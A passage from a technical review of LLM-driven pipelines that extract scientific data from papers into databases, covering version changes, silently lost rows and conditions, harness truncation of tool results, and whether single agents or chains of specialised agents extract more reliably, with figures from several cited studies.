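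When AutoTPD's team combined the pipeline's records with the handmade databases, they avoided duplicates by taking all the records for any one paper from a single source. If the pipeline had processed a paper, the pipeline's records replaced the handmade ones. This rule can discard a value that only a handmade database had, such as one that a person had read from a figure.

### Changes midway through a corpus

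If a database grows for months, the model, prompt or schema that produced its first records may be replaced. The measurements from these projects roughly indicate how much damage such a change could do, but the projects compared versions of a pipeline and did not follow a database through a change.

Rao and colleagues ran the same prompt with three models on seven papers about molecular glues. All three extracted the main potency value with an F1 of 1.00. For the corresponding treatment time, F1 was 0.96 with GPT-5, 0.90 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.80 with DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus. The DeepSeek score varied widely between runs, so the exact gap is uncertain. But a team that switched models and checked only the potency values would have missed the difference in treatment times.

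Changes to prompts and extractors can be just as disruptive. Manoj and colleagues tried a prompt meant to improve provenance recording, but rejected it because recall collapsed. In another revision, they asked the extractor to keep conditions in the paper's own words. The number of records with an exact strain rose from 32 to 48, but the code that turned the words back into numbers introduced new errors. "Below 50 K" became exactly 50 K, and "partially relaxed" became a strain of exactly 0%. Records from before and after such a revision have the same columns but different kinds of error.

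Field names can differ even within one version. AutoTPD's first prompt specifies "Dmax_concentration", while the example in its second prompt uses "Dmax_conc". The pipeline evidently handles both, since it recovers the values. But the two names score only 0.67 on the character measure above, so a repair rule with a threshold of 0.8 would have missed the match.

Adding a field to the schema makes blanks in that field ambiguous, because the reader agent may have found no value or may have extracted the record before the field existed. Price and colleagues discovered missing fields, such as the settings for laser-assisted spraying, only after reviewing a first version of their dataset. They added the fields and extracted the whole corpus again.

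Switching versions is especially misleading in a database that adds papers as they appear, because newer papers then go through newer versions. If a new model records treatment times more often, it may look as if researchers have started reporting them more often. To separate the two explanations, a team needs to store the model, prompt and schema version with every record and run the old and new versions on some of the same papers.

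AutoTPD keeps its prompts fixed across monthly updates. A program saves a copy of the database before each update, lists names that it can't map, and blocks silent changes to existing mappings. The model behind the prompts can still change, so a team has to test a new model before using it for an update.

Extracting everything again is often the simplest remedy, since Rao and colleagues paid about 18 cents per paper and Manoj and colleagues less than 10. Hand-checked data take much more work to redo. Price and colleagues labelled 243 papers by hand, which took an average of 91 minutes each, or about 370 hours. To add another field, someone would have to reopen those papers, though finding one value may take less time than the first reading.

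## How do records and their conditions disappear?

A table with a missing row can look complete. Suppose the pipeline loses a fourth paper, D, which reports the gel electrolyte's conductivity as 0.4 mS/cm. The other three values agree closely, and their mean is still 1.2 mS/cm. With paper D, the mean would be 1.0 mS/cm, and a user would see that one laboratory measured about a third of what the others did. Checks on format, unit or provenance can't detect the loss because they only examine rows that are in the table.

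Even a very capable agent can't notice a missing record if nothing it reads indicates that the record exists. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks such as cancelling a flight reservation when two reservations fit the description. If the search returned only one of them, 36 earlier models acted on it in 79% of runs, about as often as when only one existed. Three of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, acted in 93% to 100% of runs. When the search showed one reservation but reported a total of two, these three always looked up the other one and never acted. The researchers also prove that if nothing an agent can read differs between the two situations, it will act equally often in both until it asks the user. An aggregator is in the same position when a reader agent leaves out a row.

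### Papers and figures that the reader never gets

Many records disappear before a model reads anything. Shakya and colleagues found that nine of the 13 papers missing from the search behind LitCurate were cut off by the limit on results per query and period. Such a limit removes papers only from the busiest periods, those with more results than it allows.

AutoTPD, the database of protein-degrading compounds, lost most of its potential sources to access restrictions. Rao and colleagues started from the papers behind two handmade databases:

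| Stage | Papers on molecular glues | Papers on PROTACs |
|---|---|---|
| Linked from the handmade database | 193 | 560 |
| Indexed in PubMed Central, a free archive | 108 | 303 |
| Open access and processed | 70 | 141 |
| Gave at least one record | 23 | 93 |

In the papers it processed, the pipeline missed records mainly because it doesn't read figures. Rao and colleagues examined records that were in the handmade databases but not in AutoTPD. They found that 93% of the molecular-glue records and 65% of a small sample of PROTAC records came from figures.

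The cold-spray pipeline had the same weakness. When Price and colleagues tested it on 20 papers with 80 experiments, the model returned 77 records. Twelve of these apparently came from six experiments that the model had split, so at least nine experiments were missing, rather than three. Many of these had results only in figures. The pipeline estimates whether a paper has values that the text lacks and sends likely cases to a person. In one case the estimate correctly leaned toward missing values but fell below the threshold for review.

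### Rows skipped in a dense table

Reader agents also leave out rows that are in the text they receive. AutoTPD missed 29 of the 209 PROTAC records that experts found in 15 papers. Twenty-four of the missed records came from one paper, and 21 belonged to five compounds that the model skipped entirely in a dense supplementary table. Extraction was nearly complete for most papers, so a spot check of two or three would probably have found nothing wrong.

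Omission was also the main fault of the pipeline's first prompt. With that prompt, the pipeline found only 52% of the records in seven papers about molecular glues, although the fields in the records it found had an F1 of 0.96. With an automatically refined prompt, it found all 98 records. That score is probably optimistic, because the team chose the final prompt using the same seven papers.

*Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) suggests that such gaps occur because a model asked to list everything in one pass has no criterion for deciding when the list is complete. The model may also reach its output limit. A higher limit alone wouldn't solve the problem, so in the paper's system a program controls the enumeration and the model handles one part at a time. For a table, code could number the rows and require an answer for each, even if the answer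 is "no relevant value".

### A cut that removes the same field every time

A tool can return complete data, but the model may receive only part of it because the harness often shortens long results. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, measured this loss in their own agent, which searched recordings of Linux system activity for the causes of deliberately introduced faults. Over 720 runs, the harness cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results, and every cut left broken JSON. The largest prompt filled only 5.75% of the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, so lack of space wasn't the reason for the cuts.

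The harness kept only the first 6,000 characters of each long result. The fields always came in the same order, so this always removed the later ones. The model received one list of containers, the isolated units in which programs run, in 4.7% of 742 calls, while it received a neighbouring list from the same results in 99.3%.

A tool that returns data from papers could fail in the same way. Suppose it puts values from the running text first and values from tables second, and the harness cuts the result here:

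```json
{"text_values": [{"value": 1.2, "unit": "mS/cm"}], "table_values": [{"val
```

The model receives the value from the text but no indication of how many table rows followed it. Short papers fit within the limit, so a test on a few of them wouldn't reveal the problem.

The agent correctly diagnosed 40 to 55 of 60 faults when the evidence was in the surviving list, and 0 to 24 of 60 when it was in the other list. The two groups contained different kinds of fault, which might differ in difficulty, so Sehgal and colleagues repaired the harness to cut only between whole rows and keep every field. They then restored the old way of cutting while holding the model, tools and task fixed. The figures after the first column are medians per run.

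| Configuration | Correct diagnoses | Tool calls | Results cut | Computations | Findings per computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 14 of 15 | 53 | 0 | 18 | 0.61 |
| Old cut | 15 of 15 | 68 | 27 | 32 | 0.34 |
| Old cut, fields in reverse order | 15 of 15 | 76 | 30 | 36 | 0.31 |
| Reverse order, no cut | 10 of 10 | 48 | 0 | 16 | 0.61 |

Reversing the fields moved the evidence into the part that the harness deleted. Contrary to the team's prediction, accuracy did not fall. The faulty process caused 14% of all recorded activity, so it appeared near the top of every sorted table the agent made. The agent could therefore still reach the same answer, though it made 43% more tool calls and ran twice as many computations. An agent looking for a measurement in a paper may have no other way to find it. If a conductivity appears only in row 40 of a supplementary table, the agent has to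 know that row 40 exists before it can request that row.

A recording from a real deployment with 21 containers came closer to that situation. The faulty service was one of five similar ones and didn't stand out. The relevant listing was more than five times the limit, and truncating it removed all 128 records of the kind that held the evidence. The agent named the right service in 3 of 6 runs with the repaired harness and in 0 of 5 with the old truncation. This result is only suggestive, because if truncation made no difference, all three successes would fall in the repaired group about 12% of the time.

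The loss is much better established than its effect on accuracy. Sehgal and colleagues replayed 864 stored results without a model. The old truncation method broke every result over the limit, and the repaired method broke none. The old method broke half of the process listings but only 1% of the short summaries, which is a bad sign for extraction, where most outputs are lists.

They also examined the code of seven agent frameworks. Two cut tool results by position: langchain-core keeps the first 500 characters, and smolagents deletes the middle of results longer than 20,000 characters. Three don't cut tool results, and one cuts only its own tracing data. The seventh has a tool that cuts at line breaks and adds a notice of the cut.

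All of these runs used one harness and one model to diagnose systems, and the controlled experiment had only five recordings of each kind of fault. We can't estimate from them how often a pipeline for scientific papers cuts its data. But the cut depends only on the length of the text and the order of its fields, so the same code would damage a list of conductivities as it did a list of containers.

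Telling an agent that a result was cut probably helps it recover. *TurnCost* (2026) found 518 cut results in the records of coding agents. When the notice included advice on how to narrow the search, the agents narrowed it in 76.9% of their next actions, compared with 44.0% after a notice without advice. Only 50 of the notices lacked advice, and the study didn't establish whether the agents recovered the right content.

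### When an empty answer could mean anything

Data can also disappear between agents. In another set of runs by Sehgal and colleagues, the harness didn't require worker agents to report their results, and 98 of 554 passed nothing to the stage that made the diagnosis. About half of all workers had stopped at their step limit. Some of the 98 may have had nothing to report, but the next stage treated every missing report as "nothing found". The repaired harness passes results on automatically.

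An extraction pipeline could easily mistake a failed search for a paper with no relevant data, because many papers contain none. In AutoTPD, 47 of the 70 processed papers on molecular glues gave no record, so one more empty answer would look normal. The reader agent should return a status with its data, so that the aggregator can distinguish a completed search from one that ran out of steps or never started. AutoTPD's prompt asks for an empty list when a supplementary file contains nothing new. The empty list distinguishes a finished check from a crash, but a model that overlooks a table will also return one.

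### Losing count, and merging too much

If an aggregator writes the final table itself, asking it how many rows it received and kept would be a poor safeguard. In *OpenQlaw*, Pandey, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested counting with an assistant for microscope images of crystals a few atoms thick. A specialised model lists the flakes it finds, and a general model, Qwen3-VL-32B, answers questions about the list. When asked to count all the flakes, the general model gave the length of the list in only 6 of 60 trials. In one trial it reported 97 flakes as 100, and 43% of its answers were multiples of five.

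Pandey and colleagues tested whether the format was the cause by giving the general model stored lists from 228 images in three forms, with 684 trials per form.

| Form of the list | Exact counts, all lists | 16 to 20 items | 51 to 80 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 40% | 31% | 4% |
| Structured record | 42% | 15% | 0% |
| Structured record and a counting function in code | 100% | 100% | 100% |

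Structure alone made almost no difference to the model's counting. With 51 to 80 items in a structured record, its typical count was about 15% too low. A wrong count doesn't remove any rows itself, but it makes missing rows impossible to notice. The experiment tested only one openly available model, and stronger models may count better.

Even the counting function depends on the model to select the right list. In 12 of 60 trials with the full assistant, the model chose a shorter list containing only the specialised model's final selection, and the function counted it perfectly. The total error therefore has two parts:

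reported count − true count = (reported count − list length) + (list length − true count).

The counting function reduces the first bracket to zero. The second remains if the list is incomplete or is the wrong one.

Merging can also remove rows when it treats different measurements as duplicates. In *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a new company record belonged to a group of records for one French supplier. Showing sixteen group members instead of one, with the new record unchanged, raised the rate of false matches with similarly named companies by 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points in six open models, by 24.0 points in Claude Sonnet 5, and by 22.0 points in Claude Haiku 5.5.

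Larger groups also helped the models recognise true members, but mostly by making them accept more records overall. One false merge then made others more likely. When shown a group of four records, Qwen2.5-32B wrongly accepted another record from an outside company in 30.8% of cases, and in 55.1% if one of the four already came from that company. In a database that keeps one row per group, each false merge would delete a measurement.

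The effect didn't appear with Czech and Bulgarian suppliers, where a single record with its full address was enough to identify the company. This suggests that a measurement record with its material, sample and conditions would be safer to merge than one with only a material name, although Han and colleagues didn't test scientific data.

### Conditions that vanish while the value survives

A record can stay in the dataset but become useless because its conditions are missing. Manoj and colleagues found 51 records of crystals under different strains that had lost their strain labels during harmonisation. The coefficients were intact, but no one could tell which strain each one belonged to. A condition can also lose part of its meaning, as when "below 50 K" became "50 K". To guard against this in its potency fields, AutoTPD prompts the model to keep signs such as ~, < and > exactly as printed.

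Manoj and colleagues measure the damage with an indistinguishable fraction, Φ. They group records that share the same material, tensor component, source paper and recorded conditions. If the largest value in a group exceeds the smallest by more than 10%, every record in the group counts as indistinguishable:

Φ = (number of records in such groups) / (number of all records).

Suppose a paper reports the gel's conductivity as 1.2 mS/cm at 25 °C and 4.0 mS/cm at 60 °C. Each record is in its own group when the temperatures are included, so Φ is 0. If the temperatures are lost, both records are in the same group, Φ is 1, and a model trained on them would receive identical inputs with different answers.

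For 232 accepted electro-optic records, Φ was 0.72 when the groups used only temperature and strain as conditions and 0.39 when they used every recorded field. In the latter case, 39% of the records still contradicted another record, and no recorded field explained the difference. Not all of these conflicts come from lost context, since a mislabelled value can also cause one.

AutoTPD shows that a pipeline can extract values much more reliably than their conditions. Over three runs on PROTAC papers, it found almost every value of Dmax (maximum degradation) but left the treatment time blank in 122 of the 352 cases where experts had recorded one. Rao and colleagues attribute the low score for this field to times that the pipeline inferred from context. But under their scoring rules, an inferred time counts as a false positive when the experts recorded none, so inferred times can't explain the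 blanks.

Converting a document to text can remove a condition before the reader agent starts. In an audit of papers on quantum-mechanical simulations, *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows* (2026) found six settings (6.7%) that were in the PDF but not in the converted text. Splitting the text into chunks can also separate figures from their conditions. In the Gujarat financial report, Tamang and colleagues found that 73.8% of the 800-character chunks with table figures had no year. Copying headers into each chunk reduced that share to 30.1%. Larger chunks barely helped after that, so some years were missing for reasons other than chunk length.

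Colour is especially easy to lose because the words remain without it. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads*, asked models to list the requirements that were marked in red or highlighted in policy documents. F1 was 0.69 when the converted text preserved the formatting and 0.15 with docling, a popular converter that drops it. With docling's text, the model wrongly listed unmarked requirements about four times as often, guessing instead of reporting that it couldn't tell. Similarly, if a scientific table used red for values from earlier work and the converter dropped the colour, the reader agent might record those values as new measurements.

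### Making the rows add up

Many losses after extraction are easy to detect if the harness gives every row an ID and a final outcome. For each paper,

rows found = accepted + held + rejected + merged as duplicates.

If three rows merge into one, one counts as accepted and two as merged. In this invented run, the aggregator received 40 rows:

| Paper | Found | Accepted | Held | Rejected | Merged | Unexplained |
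|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 19 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 40 | 29 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Two rows from paper C have no outcome, so the harness should stop and list their IDs. If the aggregator drops one row and writes another twice, the totals still match, so the harness has to compare IDs to find both mistakes.

In the electro-optic pipeline's latest run, the 816 candidate values comprised 414 accepted, 215 held and 187 rejected, which accounts for all of them. Each of the 402 held or rejected values has at least one reason, and some have several, for a total of 535 reasons. A program therefore has to check the balance by counting outcomes rather than reasons. A person can use the reasons to review all the values held for a missing condition and perhaps restore them. AutoTPD also checks row counts before each release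 and restores the previous version if a critical check fails.

A pipeline can account for every candidate record and still produce a very incomplete database. The electro-optic pipeline accounted for every candidate, but its recall against 303 hand-checked values was only 0.48. If paper C contains 25 measurements and the reader agent returns 19, the accounting starts with those 19 and never includes the other six.

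Starting the count at an earlier stage exposes some of these rows. Code can count the papers in the search results, the supplementary files in each paper and the rows in each converted table, then require a recorded outcome for each. This would probably have caught AutoTPD's five missing compounds if the converter preserved their rows. It wouldn't catch a paper outside the search results or a number that appears only as a point on a graph. Finding those requires a list made outside the pipeline, such as the handmade databases that revealed AutoTPD's missing figures.

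### Why clustered losses bias a dataset

Losing rows at random makes a dataset smaller but leaves its averages roughly right. The losses described here depend on the paper, the table or the format, so they can also skew the averages. For example, suppose ten electrolyte papers each report two successful materials at 5 mS/cm in the main text and eight weaker ones at 1 mS/cm in a supplementary table. The true mean is 1.8 mS/cm. Losing half of all rows at random would leave the mean close to 1.8, but losing the supplementary tables would raise it to 5, and adding more papers of the same kind wouldn't correct it.

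Failing to read other formats would distort the data in other ways. A pipeline that can't read figures will miss properties that researchers usually plot, such as conductivity over a range of temperatures. One that can't read scanned pages will miss older work, so a chart of records per year may exaggerate how fast the field grew.

A single recall score doesn't show these differences, so a team should measure recall separately for text, tables, supplementary files and figures. If the pipeline finds a quarter of the rows in supplementary tables, an analyst can give each extracted row four times the weight in an average. This works only if the extracted rows resemble the missing ones, and it can't recover compounds with no extracted rows, like the five that AutoTPD skipped.

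## Is one agent safer than a chain of specialised agents?

Many of the failures described so far happen at a hand-off. For example, a value is passed on without the unit in its table header, a field changes meaning, or an empty answer is mistaken for a finished search. The design with the fewest hand-offs is a single agent that reads the paper, converts the units, checks its work and writes the finished record.

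There are still good reasons to divide the work. A model can follow instructions for one narrow job more easily than a schema with hundreds of fields. Several hundred papers rarely fit into one context window, so a large corpus has to be split. A separate checker can catch some mistakes that the agent that read the paper would repeat. According to Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, developers often go further and assume that more agents are better.

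The argument against splitting the work between agents is that each stage passes on only what its instructions specify. Suppose a paper gives a gel electrolyte's conductivity as 1.2 mS/cm at 25 °C and 4.0 mS/cm at 60 °C, and a reader agent is instructed to list all conductivities and all temperatures. It returns 1.2, 4.0, 25 and 60. Every number is right, but the next stage has to guess which temperature belongs to which conductivity.

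### What an ordinary hand-off costs

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured this kind of loss on mathematics problems, which they split among several calls to the same model. In their main pipeline, the first call listed the quantities and the question, a later call turned them into an arithmetic expression, and the last gave the answer in a fixed format. In one version, each later call saw only the previous call's output. In the other, it also saw the original problem, while the model, the instructions and the limit on output length stayed the same. The decomposition tax is the difference between the two:

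tax = accuracy with the problem shown again − accuracy with only the previous output.

The largest tax in the 118 main tests was 40.5 percentage points, for Google's Gemma 3 12B on the MATH-500 problem set. The other three rows are for the newest models in the study.

| Model | Only the previous output | Problem shown again | Tax (points) | One call, no pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.0% | 55.5% | 40.5 | 79.5% |
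| Gemma 4 12B | 45.0% | 82.0% | 37.0 | 86.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5% | 78.0% | 22.5 | 81.5% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 55.5% | 65.5% | 10.0 | 71.0% |

Most losses were smaller. They averaged 15.2 points in pipelines with a stage that condensed the problem to a list, and 3.9 points where the stage restated it in prose. Condensing can do more harm because it drops the relationships between quantities. Suppose Anna has 12 apples and Ben has 3 fewer than twice as many, so together they have 33. A list of the quantities contains 12, 3 and "twice", which is too little information for a later call to determine whether Ben has 21 apples, 27 or some other number.

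Bu and colleagues tested whether a longer prompt helps a model even if the added text contains nothing useful. As a placebo, they replaced all but at most one word of the problem with blanks. This added at least 60% as many extra tokens as the real problem did, but accuracy fell by 1.0, 0.5 and 1.0 points on the three models tested. Showing half of the problem's words also recovered almost none of the lost accuracy. They ran the placebo only on the second set of problems, GSM-Hard, and didn't test whether a pipeline without the problem could make up the loss by using the same number of tokens for more reasoning.

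### Keep the relationships, and show the source after the loss

A small change in one instruction removed most of the tax. In a three-stage pipeline, Bu and colleagues asked a stage to pass on either the quantities and the question alone, or these plus "every relationship stated between them". They also varied whether the stage wrote prose or a list. The tax for Gemma 3 12B on MATH-500 was:

| What the stage passes on | As prose | As a list |
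|---|---|---|
| Quantities and question | 11.5 points | 36.5 points |
| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 points | 7.0 points |

With list output, the added clause lowered the tax for all nine models on MATH-500 and for three of four on GSM-Hard. A data pipeline can't switch to prose, because a program has to read the output. But it can keep each value linked to its unit, material and temperature by putting them in one record instead of separate lists.

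If only one later stage can see the source again, it should be the stage after the lossy hand-off. Bu and colleagues tested this in a pipeline whose second stage passed a condensed list to the third. For Gemma 3 12B on MATH-500, showing the problem again to the third stage raised accuracy by 23.5 points, compared with 25.0 points for showing it to every stage. Showing it to the second stage lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, presumably because that stage still wrote the same kind of list. Showing it to the third stage worked better than showing it to the second for all seven models on both sets of problems. In an extraction pipeline, this would mean giving the source paper to the agent that merges or converts the records. Giving it to the reader agent again doesn't help an aggregator that receives only the reader's output.

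Letting a later stage reason freely doesn't replace giving it the source. Bu and colleagues preregistered a prediction that a stage free to work the problem out afresh wouldn't need to see the original, but their test contradicted it. In the pipeline built for that test, Gemma 3 12B gained 46.0 points when a stage that could reason freely was shown the problem again, and only 9.0 points when a stage restricted to writing an expression was shown it.

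The pipeline usually lost to a single call, even when the problem was visible at every stage. The main four-stage design won only 17 of 104 comparisons against a single call, and all designs together won 127 of 444. Where a single call had clearly beaten the pipeline, showing the problem again closed a median of 63% of the gap.

These results come from openly available models with 1 to 24 billion parameters. On the one task without mathematics that gave usable results, the tax was smaller in all four comparisons, and in one of them showing the task again slightly hurt performance. The 40.5 points therefore can't be used as an estimate for extraction, where a value often needs only copying and a strong model may do the reading. The mechanism probably still applies, because a merging agent can't recover a condition that the reading agent left out.

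### One agent with tools against a fixed pipeline

The dark-matter project described earlier includes a large comparison on real papers. Yuan and Ramanathan built two ways to extract an upper-limit curve from a paper. Both use the same daily search for new papers and the same final steps, in which code adds the curve to the repository's plots and a physicist reviews it.

The fixed pipeline tries up to five sources of values: numerical files supplied with the paper, tables, running text, the line coordinates stored in a PDF figure, and a model's tracing of the figure as an image. Code then chooses among the results by applying tests in a set order, starting with whether the values are physically possible. The reliability of the source is taken into account only after several such tests.

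The agent instead gets the PDF, a prompt with the required units and output format, and tools for running code, searching files and downloading the paper's source files. It decides how to read the figure, converts the values itself and can revise a curve that does not match a number in the text. Each session is limited to 30 minutes and $10.

A curve counts as a success if it overlaps the reference curve over more than 90% of the mass range, measured both ways, and at least 90% of the compared values agree within a factor of two.

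| Model | One agent with tools | Fixed pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 52.6% | 20.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 16.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.6% | 3.4% |

The benchmark has 329 papers, but the percentages cover only those with a curve that could be scored, which were 272 for the Fable 5 agent and 249 for its pipeline. On the 248 papers scored for both, the agent succeeded on 54.8% and the pipeline on 21.0%. Out of all 329 papers, the agent succeeded on about 43% and the pipeline on about 16%.

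The agent's advantage was mostly in the accuracy of the values it extracted. With Fable 5, the agent covered enough of the mass range in 64.0% of cases and the pipeline in 54.6%, a fairly modest gap. But at least 90% of the values were close enough in 79.4% of the agent's curves, compared with 43.3% of the pipeline's. For one axion search, the pipeline took only a few approximate values from the text, while the agent extracted the detailed curve from the figure. In another paper, the researchers had applied a statistical correction to the plotted curve to get the official limit. The pipeline copied the plotted curve correctly, whereas the agent recovered the corrected limit.

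The comparison is between two complete workflows, so it can't separate the effect of fewer hand-offs from that of better tools or the chance to revise. It probably doesn't favour the agent unfairly, because Yuan and Ramanathan had refined some of the pipeline's rules on papers from the same benchmark. Haiku with full freedom did worse than Fable 5 in the rigid pipeline, so in that comparison the choice of model mattered more than the choice of workflow.

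Giving an agent more freedom makes some of its results less predictable. When Yuan and Ramanathan ran the Fable 5 agent twice on the same papers, the typical error in a curve changed by a median of only 0.002 dex, but for seven of 92 papers it changed by at least 0.1 dex, or about 26%. The two largest changes occurred because the agent chose a different physical scenario or rescaling the second time. Either choice could produce a smooth, plausible curve.

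Nearly half of the scored curves still fail, so the system needs a human reviewer. It plots each proposed limit in red with all existing limits in grey, so a physicist can judge it without reading code. The fixed pipeline has run on new papers since summer 2026, but none of its proposals has entered the community's repository. Yuan and Ramanathan have since made the agent their default method. They estimate its median cost at $1.48 per paper, but haven't measured how much reviewer time it saves.

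### When extra stages add empty tables

Some agents don't benefit from tools and freedom. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (Lu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared three designs on 90 papers about intercropping, which means growing two or more crops together. Each record had 42 fields and had to link a mixture's yields to those of the same crops grown alone under comparable conditions.

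Lu and colleagues tested three designs with each of six openly available models. The first used a single prompt to ask for all the records. The second used one call to tag the relevant passages and another to build records from the tagged text. The third used a team of agents that planned the work, labelled evidence with tools and then refined the records. They scored the output from 0 to 1, with deductions for wrong, unsupported and missing values. The single prompt was the most consistent design and had the highest mean score, 0.577, still far too low for unsupervised use.

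The agent team had a further weakness. Added up over the six models, the 540 runs of each design ended as follows:

| Design | Table with records | Empty table | No output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 423 | 3 | 114 |
| Tag, then extract | 396 | 10 | 134 |
| Agent team | 350 | 116 | 74 |

The team produced a file more often than the other designs did, but more than a fifth of its runs ended in an empty table. All 90 papers came from a published dataset compiled by hand, so no table was empty because its paper lacked data.

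Lu and colleagues had already rejected two other agent designs, in which a model repeatedly reasons about its work, because errors often accumulated over the extra steps. Their models were much smaller than those used in the dark-matter agent. They chose openly available models partly to avoid sending unpublished research to commercial providers, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest commercial models would perform in the same roles.

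### Stages that keep a link to the text

A staged pipeline can also beat a single call. In *Reliable End-to-End Material Information Extraction from the Literature*, Wang, Raj and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's o3-mini to extract 47 fields for each of 396 alloys in 100 papers. The first stage lists every material with its composition and processing. For each material, the second stage extracts its internal structure and the third extracts its mechanical properties. A final stage checks everything against the original text. With source tracking, every stage must also record the basis in the text for each value and pass it on.

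| | Single pass | Stages without source tracking | Stages with source tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.914 | 0.972 | 0.978 |
| Recall | 0.828 | 0.814 | 0.940 |
| F1 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 0.959 |
| Materials missed | 37 | 43 | 13 |
| Materials invented | 12 | none reported | 0 |

Splitting the task into stages raised precision but, on its own, slightly lowered recall. One source paper compared two treatments of the same alloy, calling them "the FSA specimen" and "the FSP condition". Without the surrounding text, the later stages couldn't identify which materials these names referred to, and the FSP material disappeared from the dataset. With source tracking, the stages kept that text, and recall rose by 12.6 points.

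Wang and colleagues did not test a single pass with source tracking. They think tracking needs several stages, but a single call can also return a supporting quotation with every value. Without that test, we can't tell how much the stages contributed to the final score. The reference data may also favour the models somewhat, because one of the reviewers compared a draft of it with a model's output before the team finalised it.

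In *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract a lung-cancer trial's results for different groups of patients in one call. Eight of the 12 rows had at least one error, and the model left out two rows. In two groups, it swapped the median survival times for the new drug and chemotherapy. Each number came from the trial, but the swap reversed which treatment appeared to work better.

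Their multi-agent system used the same model and recovered the whole table. Three agents first searched the publications for every name of a treatment, patient group or outcome, and another agent used these names to build an empty table with fixed columns. An extraction agent then filled in the cells. Although the roles were separate, this agent could always return to the PDF, which it reread to correct its entries over several rounds.

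This example is one table from one trial, chosen to illustrate how a single call can fail. The single call also included no step for rereading the answer, so the comparison doesn't show that several agents are better than one agent that checks its work. Ren and colleagues note that stronger models make fewer such errors in one call, at a higher cost. Some of these researchers work for HopeAI, which supplied one of the models in their wider tests.

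Their test on selecting trials was much larger. Five agents, all running the same model, independently judged whether each of more than 2,200 cancer trials met the criteria, and reconsidered when they disagreed. With a DeepSeek model, the share of eligible trials found rose from 58.3% with one agent to 92.6% with the team. Every agent reads the original trial entry, so this arrangement isn't a chain. People also decided some of the cases the agents left open, so the gain isn't due to the agents alone.

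### Does a team multiply errors by 17?

Discussions of agent teams often cite the Google Research project's finding that independent agents amplify errors 17.2-fold and centrally directed ones 4.4-fold. The study covers 260 combinations of model, team design and task, with six sets of tasks ranging from financial analysis to software repair. In the current version, the two figures are "trace-level" measurements, with one value for each team design, from an analysis of the agents' working logs. They don't compare how often the teams failed at their tasks.

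We can calculate that second comparison from the reported success rates. A single agent succeeded in 46.6% of cases, so it failed in 53.4%. Independent agents failed in 63.0%, or 1.18 times as often (63.0 / 53.4).

| Design | Tasks solved | Failures relative to one agent | Trace-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents, answers combined at the end | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
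| Agents that debate with each other | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Agents under a central director | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Central director plus direct contact between agents | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

A simple bound confirms that 17.2 can't be a ratio of failure rates. Suppose each of n workers fails with probability p, and the team fails whenever any worker does. Then

P(team fails) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ n·p.

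The team therefore fails at most n times as often as one worker. The independent teams had three agents, so they could fail at most 3 times as often as the single agent if each of their agents was as reliable. The single agent failed 53.4% of the time, so even a team that always failed would fail only 1 / 0.534, or 1.87, times as often.

The trace-level amplification figures may still describe how mistakes multiply in the logs, but they did not detectably help predict average performance once the study's statistical model included the other measures of coordination (p = 0.66). Direct checks of factual errors also showed smaller effects than the trace-level figures. Teams whose members or director checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while independent agents made 4.6% more.

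The averages combine very different results on individual tasks. A team with a central director scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents can look into revenue, costs and the market separately. On a Minecraft planning task, where every step changes the materials available for the next, a team of independent agents scored 70.0% lower than a single agent. All designs had the same total token budget, so each member of a team had fewer tokens to work with than a single agent did. An extraction project can usually give each paper its own token budget, which removes part of that disadvantage.

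Another of the study's conclusions is that teams bring little benefit once a single agent solves more than about 45% of tasks. The evidence for this threshold is weaker than it appears. The strictest test supports the finding that tasks which are easier for one agent are also easier for teams, but the separate term for a shrinking benefit is not statistically significant (p = 0.105). The threshold predicted the outcome in 15 of 16 combinations of models and task sets, but these included only two task sets, which is a small basis for a general rule.

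### Divide the papers, keep each record whole

Extracting data from many papers resembles the financial task more than the planning task, because reading paper A doesn't change what paper B contains. Dividing the papers among several agents doesn't multiply errors as the bound might suggest. If a database has 1,000 records and each has a 2% chance of being wrong, about 20 will be wrong on average, whether one agent reads every paper or a hundred agents share them. The number rises only if dividing the work makes individual records less reliable, for instance because the agents interpret a field differently.

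Within a single paper, the evidence favours having one agent do all the work on a record. The value, its unit, the sample and the temperature may be spread across a table, a caption and the methods section, and an agent that sees all three can connect them. A sensible starting point is therefore one capable agent with tools for opening figures and running calculations. If a supplementary table has 200 rows, the harness can divide them among several calls, as long as each call also receives the headers, the footnotes and the description of the samples.

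The aggregator also needs access to the source. Copying the full text into every stage uses more tokens for a scientific paper than for a short mathematics problem, but the aggregator doesn't need every page every time. It can receive each record with its provenance and open the original table when two values conflict.

A further agent, like a second gate, is worth adding mainly if it tests something different. To find out whether it helps, a team can run the single agent and the longer pipeline on the same hand-checked papers, with the same model, source access and token budget. Otherwise, the team may mistake a gain from rereading the paper for a gain from having more agents.

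## How accurate are complete literature-to-database pipelines?

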